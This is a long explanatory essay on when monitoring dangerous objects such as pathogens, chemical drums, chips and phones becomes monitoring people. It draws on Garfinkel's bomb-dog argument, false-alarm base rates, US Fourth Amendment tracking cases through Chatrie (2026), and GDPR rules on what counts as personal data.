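# When monitoring dangerous objects becomes monitoring people

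## Watching things instead of people: the idea and its simplest example

Artifact monitoring means collecting information to learn whether a dangerous thing is present, where it is or where it is going. The artifact can be physical, such as a pathogen, a chemical, a drone or one of the specialised chips that run large AI systems, or digital, such as a piece of malware. A laboratory does this kind of monitoring when it tests a city's sewage for a virus. Person monitoring means collecting information to learn who someone is, where they go, what they do or whom they deal with, as when a police force tracks a suspect's phone.

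Some people who worry about new weapons would like to rely on artifact monitoring as far as possible. If a small group could one day kill millions, they reason, society has to find the pathogen or the bomb, but it may not have to learn anything about everybody else. This seems more or less right in the sewage case. It is harder to achieve elsewhere, because most dangerous things have an owner, a buyer or a carrier. Many also have an identifier, a number or pattern that singles out one object, such as a serial number or the IP address a network uses to find a computer. Anyone who can match the identifier to a name, through a register, another dataset or inference, can link the object to a person. A record of where the object went is then also, to some degree, a record of where the person went.

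### Why look for the danger itself

In a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, Ben Garfinkel (2018) said that someone who wants to hurt more than a few hundred people will currently find it difficult, which he thought was partly an accident of the available technology. Synthetic biology might let fairly small groups design pathogens that harm very large numbers of people, and cheap drone swarms or unusually disruptive cyber weapons might also make mass harm easier. He then imagined that anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials. Somebody would almost surely use one, and catching the planners beforehand would probably require very pervasive surveillance.

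The other danger is pervasive surveillance. Garfinkel gave the fairly mild example of Chinese provinces where cameras with facial recognition identified jaywalkers and fined them automatically, then asked what a few more decades of the same trend would do to political institutions. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a grimmer example on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. Buterin said the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use camera footage to work out who took part, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or weeks later.

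In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposes making attacks fail. The essay argues that a more secure internet leaves less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker, and that faster vaccines leave less reason to go after people for being superspreaders. This is an argument for needing less monitoring of any kind, but the essay also lists testing wastewater for pathogens and cheap, decentralised air testing among the technologies worth building.

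In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives the fullest picture of such detection by imagining a new virus in 2042. Laboratories publish its genetic sequence, and within a day people can download an update that lets a pocket air tester recognise it from a single breath or from fifteen minutes of indoor air. People put on a mask if the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive themselves. About 60% of the population goes along with this, air filters prevent much of the remaining spread, and the outbreak dies out in two months. Buterin contrasts this with a well-known hypothetical in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. The objection to the tag is that whoever runs the central system is often a source of danger too.

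The 2042 story is fiction and isn't evidence of feasibility, but it illustrates how monitoring a virus can expose people. The testers also send data to a shared dataset so that a user's software can recommend safer restaurants, and a virus reading with a time and place attached shows where somebody was standing. Buterin seems to have seen the problem. In the story, the data passes through ZK-SNARKs, cryptographic proofs that show a claim is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data, and through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can pick out one person's contribution. Without such protections, the readings would expose people even in a scenario he designed to be friendly to privacy.

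### The dog and the bag

Garfinkel's central example is much simpler. A police officer faces someone with a bag that may hold a bomb. Without tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything else in it, some of it perhaps quite personal, or leave it shut and learn nothing about the bomb. This is a simple case of the usual trade-off between privacy and security.

If the officer has a bomb-sniffing dog, the dog sniffs the bag and the officer opens it only if the dog barks. In what Garfinkel called the idealised case, the dog never errs, and the officer learns whether the bag contains a bomb and nothing else about its contents. Privacy and security no longer conflict here, because a more accurate dog finds more bombs and leads the officer to open fewer harmless bags. Garfinkel added that the dog also makes the officer more accountable. The owner can see that a dog examined the bag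 and that no officer rummaged through it, and everyone present can hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

A yes-or-no sensor, such as the dog, reports only whether the dangerous thing is present and keeps no other information. It is the cleanest form of artifact monitoring. The dog also has helpful properties that a replacement could lack. It keeps no list of the bags it has sniffed, and it works at close range, one bag at a time. Teaching it to find something new takes a trainer and patience, whereas a program that scans for one thing can often scan for another after a short edit.

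Garfinkel nevertheless wanted to apply the idea to software. A program can check the data first, as the dog checks the bag for the officer, and pass on to a human analyst only what meets some test. Cryptography can go further. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Garfinkel gave the example of a thief who robs three banks. Police would traditionally collect the records of the phone towers near all three, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that turns up each time. A protocol from 2014 returns only the names that appear in all three sets, perhaps one or two, and discloses nothing about anybody else. A 2015 protocol, which Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used, finds mismatches between companies' purchase and sales records to catch tax fraud, without collecting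 the records themselves.

These are good examples of restraint, but the output in the bank case is a name. The system involves no bomb or virus, so it monitors people, though it discloses very little. The dog argument is therefore about how much the watcher learns, not whether it watches things or people. A system could watch only objects and still build an enormous archive. People who say "we only monitor the hardware" are describing what they watch, while the dog's reputation comes mostly from how little it reveals.

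The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter on defence against new weapons, cites Garfinkel's dog and proposes a network of automatic monitors that work on the same principle. It acknowledges that some dangers are easier to isolate than others. Ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium or do anything that resembles a nuclear test, so looking for those things hardly intrudes on private life. Dangerous work in biotechnology is harder to isolate because it happens at the scale of molecules, in small laboratories, on general-purpose equipment. The chapter concludes that homes may not remain "privacy fortresses" if monitors have to look that closely.

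The other difficulty is that outsiders have trouble confirming that a private monitor isn't secretly revealing what it is supposed to withhold. The Foresight Institute describes ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency. It was designed to keep data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. This is only one case, but it shows that an agency able to build a system with such protections can usually build one without them.

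### A rule for contraband

American judges had much the same idea in drug cases decades before Garfinkel. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but if something the police do doesn't count as a "search", they need neither a warrant nor a reason to do it.

The starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Place* (1983). Officers at an airport became suspicious of Raymond Place. Agents took his luggage and held it for about 90 minutes, during which a narcotics dog reacted to one of the suitcases. They got a warrant, opened the case and found 1,125 grams of cocaine. The Court said the sniff was not a search because it leaves the luggage closed and "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics, a contraband item". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later quoted this passage.

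The legal text *Use of Dogs and Other "Binary" Investigative Techniques to Discover Contraband* points out that the declaration about dogs in *Place* was unnecessary to the result, and that neither side had briefed or argued it. Retellings tend to omit this, along with the fact that Place won. The Court held that the seizure of his luggage had violated the Fourth Amendment and that his conviction must be reversed. The sniff itself barely intruded on him, but keeping his suitcase for it was unlawful. Lower courts have generally said that a dog's sniff of a person is a search, so a different rule applies when the dog sniffs the person carrying the bag.

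A year later the Court applied the idea to a chemical test. In *United States v. Jacobsen*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1984) described how employees of a freight carrier at Minneapolis–St. Paul Airport examined a damaged package and found white powder inside eight layers of wrapping. They called a federal agent, who tested a trace of the powder and identified it as cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not an unlawful search, because a test that reveals only whether a substance is cocaine invades no privacy that the law protects. The test destroyed a trace of someone's property, but the Court thought the loss too slight to matter. Although the test identified only the powder, the wrapping carried a name and address. The agents used the test result to get a warrant for that address, went there and made arrests.

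In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while the trooper wrote out a warning, a second officer walked a narcotics dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, which held marijuana. The Court upheld the sniff even though the officers had no particular reason to suspect drugs before the dog alerted, because the sniff had not prolonged a lawful stop and could reveal only a substance that no one has a right to possess. According to LegalFix, a legal-information site, the rule in Illinois covers dogs that detect explosives as well as narcotics, as long as they work in public places, so it would cover Garfinkel's dog.

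Four years earlier, the Court had reached the opposite conclusion about a different sensor. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street, looking for heat from the lamps that people use to grow marijuana indoors, and found it. But heat escapes from a house for other reasons too, and an imager good enough to show the lamps might also show at what hour somebody takes a sauna. The Court held that this was a search. Both the imager and the dog examined things, and the agents in both cases were looking for drugs, but the Court distinguished the cases in *Caballes* because the imager could also detect lawful activity inside a home and the dog, supposedly, could not.

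The rule depends on the object being contraband, which people who apply the drug-dog reasoning to other objects may overlook. A positive test for cocaine reveals nothing that the owner is entitled to hide, since the owner is not entitled to have the cocaine. But a positive result for a drone, an AI chip or a precursor (a chemical with lawful uses that can also go into an explosive or an illegal drug) usually means that a law-abiding person owns a lawful thing, perhaps for reasons they would like to keep private. Even a flawless detector would still be reporting on innocent people. *Jacobsen* and *Caballes* don't cover lawful possession, which is by far the more common case.

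### When the dog is wrong

Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* on the ground that the infallible dog is a legal fiction. Handlers misread their dogs, dogs' sense of smell has limits, and so much American currency carries traces of cocaine that a dog may react to a wallet. Souter argued that courts therefore cannot treat the sniff as a separate event that reveals only contraband. The sniff is the first step towards opening the trunk, and if the alert was false, the police will see whatever private, legal things are inside.

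The majority answered that a mistaken alert, by itself, reveals no private information. That is true, but it seems to miss the point, since police act on alerts. Garfinkel's talk, which was about software and didn't mention Souter, suggests a better reply. An officer's hunches have an error rate too, but hardly anyone can measure it for an individual officer. With an automated system, one can measure the error rate, publish it, and have an informed argument about how many false alarms are too many. So fallibility doesn't rule out the idea, but someone has to calculate the error rate before the detector goes into use.

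Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous items and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones, and one item in a million is dangerous. Among a million items, the single dangerous one will almost certainly set off an alarm, but so will about 1,000 of the 999,999 harmless ones. An alarm therefore has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being real, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of items correctly. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change it.

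The same detector does far better on items that someone already has cause to suspect:

| Share of items that are dangerous | True alarms per million items | False alarms per million items | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

*Place* and *Jacobsen* belong near the top of this table. The officers had a suspicious traveller in one case and a hidden white powder in the other, and the test confirmed what they already suspected. Screening everybody to catch a very rare catastrophe belongs at the bottom, and that is what the proposal to detect dangerous things and leave everyone else alone would involve. A test's good record when officers already suspect something is therefore little evidence of how well it would work under that proposal.

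A second test that is as good as the first and fails for unrelated reasons will clear all but about one of the thousand false alarms, and about half the remaining alarms will be real. The requirement of unrelated reasons is hard to meet, because a second detector of the same type will react to any harmless substance that triggers the first. People who routinely handle such a substance will then set off alarms repeatedly, while most others never will.

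Each alarm also leads to a check, which may well involve a person. Someone has to stop the passenger, ring the sender or visit the address on the parcel. In the example, about a thousand innocent people are checked for each dangerous item found. The sensor collected no information about these people. They come under scrutiny only because someone has to respond to the alarm, which is the stage the dog story covers most briefly.

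### Four questions for any such system

How far a real system resembles the dog is mostly a matter of detail, and these questions bring the relevant details out.

1. Does the system put out a yes or no, or a record? A bark is over in a second. A log of readings with times and places can answer questions that nobody had in mind when the logging began, which makes it open to repurposing, the use of a monitoring system for an aim other than its original one.
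2. Does the object stay with one person? A sewage sample comes from a whole district and points at no one in it. A suitcase goes wherever the traveller goes, and a phone does so every day for years.
3. Who can do the linking? In *Jacobsen* anyone who could read the label could do it. In other systems only the manufacturer or the network operator holds the register that connects an identifier to a customer, and then the rules about who may consult that register matter more than anything about the sensor.
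4. Does acting on an alarm require a name? The owner of Buterin's air tester puts on a mask, and nobody else needs to know who they are. An officer who wants to arrest a bomber does need a name, and will often need one just to clear the thousand people who turn out to have nothing in the bag.

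## A tracked drum of chemicals, a tracked car and a tracked phone

A drug dog reacts once to a bag's contents, but a tracker keeps reporting an object's location after the object has changed hands, crossed a state line or gone indoors. In five cases since 1983, involving two containers of chemicals, a car and two phones, the US Supreme Court has had to decide when tracking an object counts as searching a person. When it does, police generally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a magistrate probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, and describe the search precisely.

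### The chloroform and the ether

*United States v. Knotts*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1983, began when the chemicals manufacturer 3M told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals that could be used to make illegal drugs. Officers found that Armstrong was now buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis dealer and delivering them to a man named Darryl Petschen. With the dealer's consent, officers hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter that sends out a regular signal, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform, which the dealer then sold to Armstrong.

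Armstrong took the drum to Petschen's house, and Petschen drove it into Wisconsin with officers behind him. When he started making evasive manoeuvres, they gave up the visual pursuit, and at about the same time they lost the signal. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked it up again, coming from a secluded cabin that Knotts occupied. The officers watched the cabin on and off for three days and got a warrant. They found a drug laboratory inside, with enough chemicals to make 14 pounds of amphetamine, and the drum under a barrel outside.

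All nine justices agreed that the evidence was admissible. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a driver on public roads reveals his direction and his stops to anyone watching, so police could have learned as much by following Petschen to the cabin by car. He admitted that officers had failed to follow Petschen there by sight and that the beeper had succeeded, but he thought this made the police more efficient without making them more intrusive. He also relied on the lack of any evidence in the record that officers had used the signal after locating the drum at the cabin. Knotts objected that this reasoning would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type" practices ever occurred, there would be time enough then to decide whether different principles applied.

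In *United States v. Karo* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case, agents tracked a shipment of ether for much longer. In August 1980 the Drug Enforcement Administration learned that James Karo, Richard Horton and William Harley had ordered 50 gallons of ether from a government informant in Albuquerque. The informant said they planned to use it to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the informant's consent, agents replaced one of the ten cans with one containing a beeper and had all ten painted to match.

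Karo collected the cans on 20 September and took them home. Agents next found the ether at Horton's house, where one of them could smell it from the pavement, then at Horton's father's house, then in a locker at a commercial storage facility. In October Horton emptied the locker without setting off the alarm agents had fitted to its door, and the beeper led them to a second facility. The ether stayed there until 6 February 1981, when two people loaded it into Horton's pickup. It ended up at a rented house in Taos. The agents kept their distance to avoid being noticed, but the beeper showed that the can was still in the house after the pickup had left, and again the next day. They used those readings to get a search warrant, and found cocaine and laboratory equipment.

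Seven justices held that reading the beeper inside the house was a search. An agent who entered without a warrant to look for the can would plainly have searched the house, and Justice Byron White's opinion treated checking by radio the same way. Police in Taos learned from the beeper that a particular article was inside a private home and had stayed there, which nobody outside could have known, whereas in *Knotts* they had learned only what somebody standing outside could have seen. The drums and the suspected crimes were much alike, but the cases came out differently because the police in Taos had monitored the beeper inside a home.

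At the storage facilities, the beeper was too imprecise to show which locker held the ether, so agents tracked it to the building and then followed the smell. White held that reading the beeper there was not a search because it revealed nothing about the contents of any particular locker. He added in a footnote that a more precise reading would have been a search.

Hiding the beeper was also lawful. The informant owned the ether and had agreed, and a transmitter that nobody is monitoring conveys no information. Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues disagreed. He thought a hidden tracker made the can profoundly different property, and would have required agents to get a warrant before installing it. The government still kept its evidence because the warrant application contained enough other material to justify the search.

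### How a trail adds up

The U.S. Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012) dealt with what police learn by following something on public roads for weeks, which neither beeper case had addressed. In 2005, after watching a nightclub and tapping Jones's phone, officers in Washington got a warrant to put a tracker on a Jeep in his wife's name. The warrant allowed installation only within ten days and in the District of Columbia, but agents attached a GPS device on the eleventh day, in Maryland, and tracked the Jeep for 28 days. Jeff Welty notes in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking* that only Jones drove it. Prosecutors used its trips to a stash house to tie Jones to a drug conspiracy, and he received a life sentence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*.

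The justices all agreed that this was a search but differed on why. The official ground, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Jones* (2012), was that the government had physically occupied private property by installing the device and then used it to monitor the car. That reasoning would not protect someone whose own phone reveals the same information. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought the tracking had invaded Jones's privacy, and their argument has mattered more since.

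The argument is roughly that any one of Jones's trips was public, because a stranger could have seen it, but no stranger sees all of them. Suppose a passer-by has a one in a hundred chance of noticing any particular trip, and that these chances are independent. The chance of noticing two given trips is then one in 10,000, and the chance of noticing twenty is one in 10⁴⁰. Real chances aren't independent, since a neighbour may see someone leave every morning, but the neighbour doesn't usually follow them to the clinic. So every trip may have a witness even though no one person sees the whole month's travel.

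Police could always have recorded a suspect's movements for the whole month by tailing him, but the expense protected people from such long surveillance until GPS made it cheap. Following a car for 28 days takes 672 hours, or 84 eight-hour shifts, even with one officer on duty at a time. Justice Samuel Alito argued in *Jones* that people had therefore come to reasonably expect that police would not, and mostly could not, record a car's every movement over a long period.

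A trail of locations also supports conclusions that no single reading could. One reading near a church on a Sunday may come from a worshipper, a plumber or someone stuck in traffic. Readings there on eighteen Sundays in a row are much stronger evidence that the person worships there, and the trail will also show when they stopped going.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) brought this argument to phones. After a series of robberies around Detroit, one of the arrested men gave police the phone numbers of possible accomplices. Investigators obtained location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone under a statute that required no warrant. A wireless carrier's records show which cell site a phone connects to and when, and so roughly where it is. Constitutional Law Reporter's *SCOTUS Rules Police Need Warrant for Cell Phone Location Data* gives the total as 12,898 location points over 127 days,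 about 101 a day. The records placed the phone near four of the robberies when they happened. But they also showed whether Carpenter had slept at home on a given night and gone to his usual church on Sunday, according to a news report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Supreme Court Rules That Cell Phone Site Data Is Protected*.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search. People get out of their cars, but they take their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices. The records also let police look into the past, because the carriers had been recording everybody all along, while agents have to choose a car before they can track it. The Court noted that the only limit on how far back police could look was how long the carriers kept the records, mostly five years.

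The accumulation argument's weak point is that it needs a threshold, and no number of days is obviously right. *Carpenter* held that seven days of records were enough and left shorter periods undecided. (The 127 days came from one carrier. The court order to a second carrier covered seven days, but that carrier produced two, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018).) If six days had been exempt, police might have asked for six days, waited and asked again. The next case involved a period of two hours.

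### Nineteen phones near a credit union

In *Carpenter* the police had a suspect and wanted to know where his phone had been. With a geofence warrant, they start with the time and place of a crime, draw a virtual perimeter around the place, and require a company to disclose which phones were inside. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports that Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The data came from Location History, a feature that over 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes and could locate the phone to within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on.

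On 20 May 2019, at about 4:50 pm, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but police could learn nothing else. On 14 June they applied for a warrant covering the area within 150 metres of the credit union, about seven hectares that included a church next door.

The warrant followed a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement. Google would first hand over the positions of every phone in the circle, without names, for the hour around the robbery. Officers would choose some of those phones, and Google would supply two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle, still without names. Finally, officers would choose from this smaller group, and Google would identify the users.

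| Step | What Google handed over | Area | Time span | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions without names | 150 metres around the credit union | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Positions without names | Anywhere | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names and contact details | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Of the three, the government charged only Chatrie.

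The data in the second step included no names, and Google held the official link between phone and user, but the movements offered another way to identify people. For three of the nine phones, the data showed journeys to and from private homes, a school and a hospital. Someone with a trail that ends at a house can often work out the name from a property register or by ringing the bell.

The lower courts could not agree on whether any of this was a search. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which covers officers who reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be defective. The full Fourth Circuit appeals court split seven to seven on the search question and upheld the result in a single sentence.

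On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, argued that the Court's concerns in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly here. The carrier's records in that case had located a phone to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, and Google's were far more precise. People also used Location History as a sort of diary, to look up where they had eaten or walked, which made the records more their own than a carrier's technical logs.

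The government's main reply was that two hours is too short to reveal much about a life. At one reading every two minutes, two hours comes to about 60 points, compared with Carpenter's 12,898. Kagan answered that one visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private enough, and that a search has never needed a minimum size. An officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Her most interesting answer was that police could take a short extract because Google had stored everything, and hindsight let them choose the hours they wanted. This argument concerns how much data the police can choose from, rather than how much they took, which was the issue in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. It avoids the threshold problem, but makes the number of points police collect nearly irrelevant.

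The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give a business. The original cases concerned bank records and dialled phone numbers. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. She also noted that the prompt omitted how often the feature would record their location.

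Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote for different reasons. He would ask whose property the records were rather than what privacy people reasonably expect. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his Location History, so Gorsuch counted it among the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. He also asked why following a man digitally for two hours should be a search when tailing him in person for just as long is not. The majority answers that no officer could have tailed everyone in the area, starting before anybody knew there would be a robbery. That is a fair answer, but it depends on the power to watch everybody and has little to do with the two hours of Chatrie's own movements.

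Alito, who had made the case against long-term tracking in *Jones*, wrote the main dissent. He thought the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants, and because the good-faith exception would probably decide Chatrie's appeal whatever the justices held. On the merits, he argued that two hours of location data around a public place, from a service Chatrie had chosen to use, was nothing like the record in *Carpenter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part on the merits and added in a short dissent that she did not object to *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part about not taking the case.

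The justices left the warrant's validity to the Fourth Circuit, which has to decide whether each of the three steps rested on probable cause and described the search precisely. It may also reconsider the good-faith exception, so Chatrie's conviction may well survive. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the second and third steps unlawful. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, and gave no criteria for doing so. Jackson noted that the police first asked for the wider data and the account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. The main restraint therefore came from Google, which had no evident duty to limit the search.

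### Suspicious drums and personal phones

The ether in *Karo* was as closely connected with drugs as the chloroform in *Knotts*, yet reading the beeper in Taos was a search. So these cases can't be reconciled by saying that chemicals on their way to a drug laboratory are practically contraband and a phone isn't, even though that distinction would fit the rule that a test which can reveal only contraband is not a search.

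The U.S. Department of Justice made this argument in its *Karo* filing, which asked specifically about a beeper in chemicals that officers reasonably believed would be used to make illegal drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make an exception, reasoning that people whom the police suspect of drug crimes have as much right to a magistrate's judgment as anybody else. Chloroform and ether are precursors rather than contraband, and the dealer in Minneapolis could sell chloroform openly. Unlike a chemical test, a location reading can show that a can is in somebody's house whether or not the can's owner has done anything wrong.

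A better explanation is that the law becomes stricter as an object's movements come to match one person's. The length of tracking alone does not account for the results:

| Case | Object | Who moved with it | Span of tracking | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* | Drum of chloroform | The buyer, then an associate | One journey | No |
| *Karo* | Can of ether | Several people in turn, often nobody | About 20 weeks, on and off | Only inside private premises |
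| *Jones* | Jeep | Jones, when he drove | 28 days | Yes |
| *Carpenter* | Phone | Carpenter, nearly all the time | 127 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Phone | Chatrie, nearly all the time | 2 hours | Yes |

Agents tracked the ether for longer than Carpenter's phone records ran, though not continuously, and the majority in *Karo* did not treat the duration as a problem. In *Chatrie*, two hours of phone tracking were enough to be one. The ether spent most of those 20 weeks in lockers, so a full log of its position would reveal very little about how Horton spent the winter. A similar log of his phone would have been close to a full account of his life. In *Chatrie*, Kagan practically equates a phone's movements with its owner's when she describes the movements of a man's phone as "meaning his own".

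How closely an object's movements match a person's explains a good deal, but not everything. A can on a shelf in Taos wasn't moving with anyone, and reading its position was a search because the can was inside a house. In *Jones*, the Court based its decision on trespass. Alito's best counterexample is the bank card, which people also carry everywhere and which leaves a detailed record of visits to clinics, churches and bars. Police still need no warrant under the Fourth Amendment for ordinary bank records. An officer tailing a suspect on foot also matches his movements exactly, and that isn't a search either. A close match seems to matter most when police can also follow anyone cheaply and look up past movements.

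### Trackers on dangerous goods

*Karo* is still the most useful of the five cases for someone who wants to put trackers in drums of precursor chemicals. It allows police to hide a tracker before delivery if the seller consents, and to follow the goods along a public road. *Jones* does not obviously change this, since the agents there attached their device to a car that Jones was already using. Police normally need a warrant to read the tracker once the goods are inside a home. The U.S. Supreme Court thought a warrant application could be precise enough if it described the object, the reasons for tracking it and how long police wanted to do so. It left open whether reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, might sometimes be enough.

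Making a tracker more accurate can make a warrant necessary. Police didn't need a warrant to use the crude beeper at the storage facility because it couldn't identify a particular locker, but they would need one for a modern tracker that could. Unlike Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog, a location tracker becomes more intrusive as it becomes more accurate, because the added detail that helps police find the drum also reveals more about the building around it.

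None of the five cases settles what happens when the buyer knows about the tracker. A supplier might sell a chemical only to customers who agree to tracking, keep the position records and hand them to police on request. Under the third-party doctrine, the customer has arguably given up any claim. *Chatrie* weakens that argument for phones, but largely because people can hardly live without phones and the services on them, and few people need a drum of ether. Alito complained that the majority offered no way to tell which other company records, such as Amazon purchase histories, now need a warrant. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, says the decision resolves significant uncertainty, but it means uncertainty about location data in the cloud. A supplier's log of where its drums are is a kind of location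 data, though not obviously the customer's.

The answer probably depends on the goods. A tank of solvent that stays at a factory is closer to the can in the locker, while a small device that one engineer takes home every night is closer to the phone. Trackers in shipments of AI chips raise the same issue. So does a court challenge to the rule that drones must broadcast their identity, since a drone's operator is usually nearby.

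A permanent archive of every drum's position would be harder to defend than a tracker in one suspicious drum. Police could wait for a crime and then look up which drums had been near it, much as they did with the phones in Midlothian. Rehnquist put off the question of dragnets in 1983, and *Chatrie* answers it only for phones. A system designed with *Karo* in mind could avoid building the archive by having each tracker transmit only if somebody moved the drum from its licensed site. On White's reasoning, there would be no search until the tracker switched on, because a silent transmitter conveys nothing. If the drum were in somebody's garage by then, the police would normally still need a warrant to read the signal.

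## When a car's serial number counts as personal data in European law

The American tracking cases depended on whether the police had carried out a search. European data protection law applies only when a record is about a person, not just a thing, and it covers garages and truck makers as well as public bodies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines "personal data" as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal ground for doing so and owes duties to the people concerned, such as telling them who else will receive it.

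A record about an object is not personal data if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can realistically identify the person it relates to.

### How a record about a thing comes to relate to a person

The usual account of "relating to" comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007). The Working Party, then the EU's independent advisory body on data protection, observed that objects usually belong to someone, stay near someone or come under someone's influence. Data about an object therefore relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or result links it to that person.

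Data relates to a person by its content when it is about that person, regardless of how anyone plans to use it. The Working Party gave the example of a passport's radio chip, which stores information about the passport's holder.

The purpose element covers data that someone uses, or is likely to use, to evaluate people, treat them in a certain way or influence their behaviour. For example, a garage's service register lists a car's mileage, faults and service dates beside its plate and engine numbers. These entries describe the car, but they also relate to its owner when the garage links the car to the owner to send a bill. If the manager uses the same entries to check how productive a mechanic has been, they relate to the mechanic as well.

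The result element covers uses of data that are likely to affect someone, even if nobody intended that. In the Working Party's example, a taxi company tracks its cabs by satellite to send the nearest one to each customer. The data describes cars and is used to save fuel and improve service, but the same positions show whether a driver speeds, takes odd routes or is resting outside the cab, so the Working Party thought data protection rules should apply. The effect can be small, as long as someone may be treated differently because of the data.

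This last element is the awkward one for artifact monitoring because it doesn't depend on the operator's intentions. Even if the taxi company tracks only its cars, the data still relates to the drivers. A cab's position matches its driver's for a whole shift, much as a phone's position matches its owner's in the American cases.

### Identifiable, but by whom?

The person must also be identifiable. The Working Party wrote that a hypothetical chance of singling someone out is not enough, and that one should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the cost of identifying the person, the benefit the holder expects, the risk of a leak, and technology that may appear while the data is stored. Someone who keeps a log for a month can mostly consider today's methods, but someone who keeps it for ten years must also allow for methods that may appear as late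 as the ninth year.

The reason for keeping data also affects whether it counts as personal. In another of the Working Party's examples, a transport company keeps a register of graffiti on its vehicles, with photographs that include the painters' "tags". The company does not know who the painters are and may never find out, but the Working Party counted the register as personal data because the company keeps it to find these people and bring claims against them. The Working Party said that calling people unidentifiable when the aim is to identify them would be "a sheer contradiction in terms". A log of dangerous objects that police keep in order to arrest whoever has them seems similar.

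It is harder to decide whether a log contains personal data when identifying someone from it requires information that the log's holder lacks but somebody else has. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered such a log in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions. Most of these sites logged the page each visitor requested, any search terms, the time, the amount of data transferred and the visitor's IP address. They did this to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. The addresses were dynamic: the internet provider assigned a new one at each connection, so only the provider could match an address to a subscriber.

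German judges pointed to a disagreement among scholars. Under an "objective" test, the IP address is personal data for everybody if anyone can identify the user. Under a "relative" test, it is personal data for the internet provider but not for a website operator who can't identify the user without disproportionate effort. A German appeal court had applied something like the relative test, and protected Breyer only where he had revealed his identity during the visit, for example by entering an email address that contained his name.

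The CJEU held that data can be personal even if no one person has all the information needed to identify someone, provided the holder of the data is reasonably likely to be able to combine the pieces. This condition is not met if the law forbids combining them, or if doing so would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law did not let internet providers give names directly to website operators. After a cyberattack, however, an operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider and prosecute. The IP address was therefore personal data for the website operator, provided the German court confirmed that this route existed.

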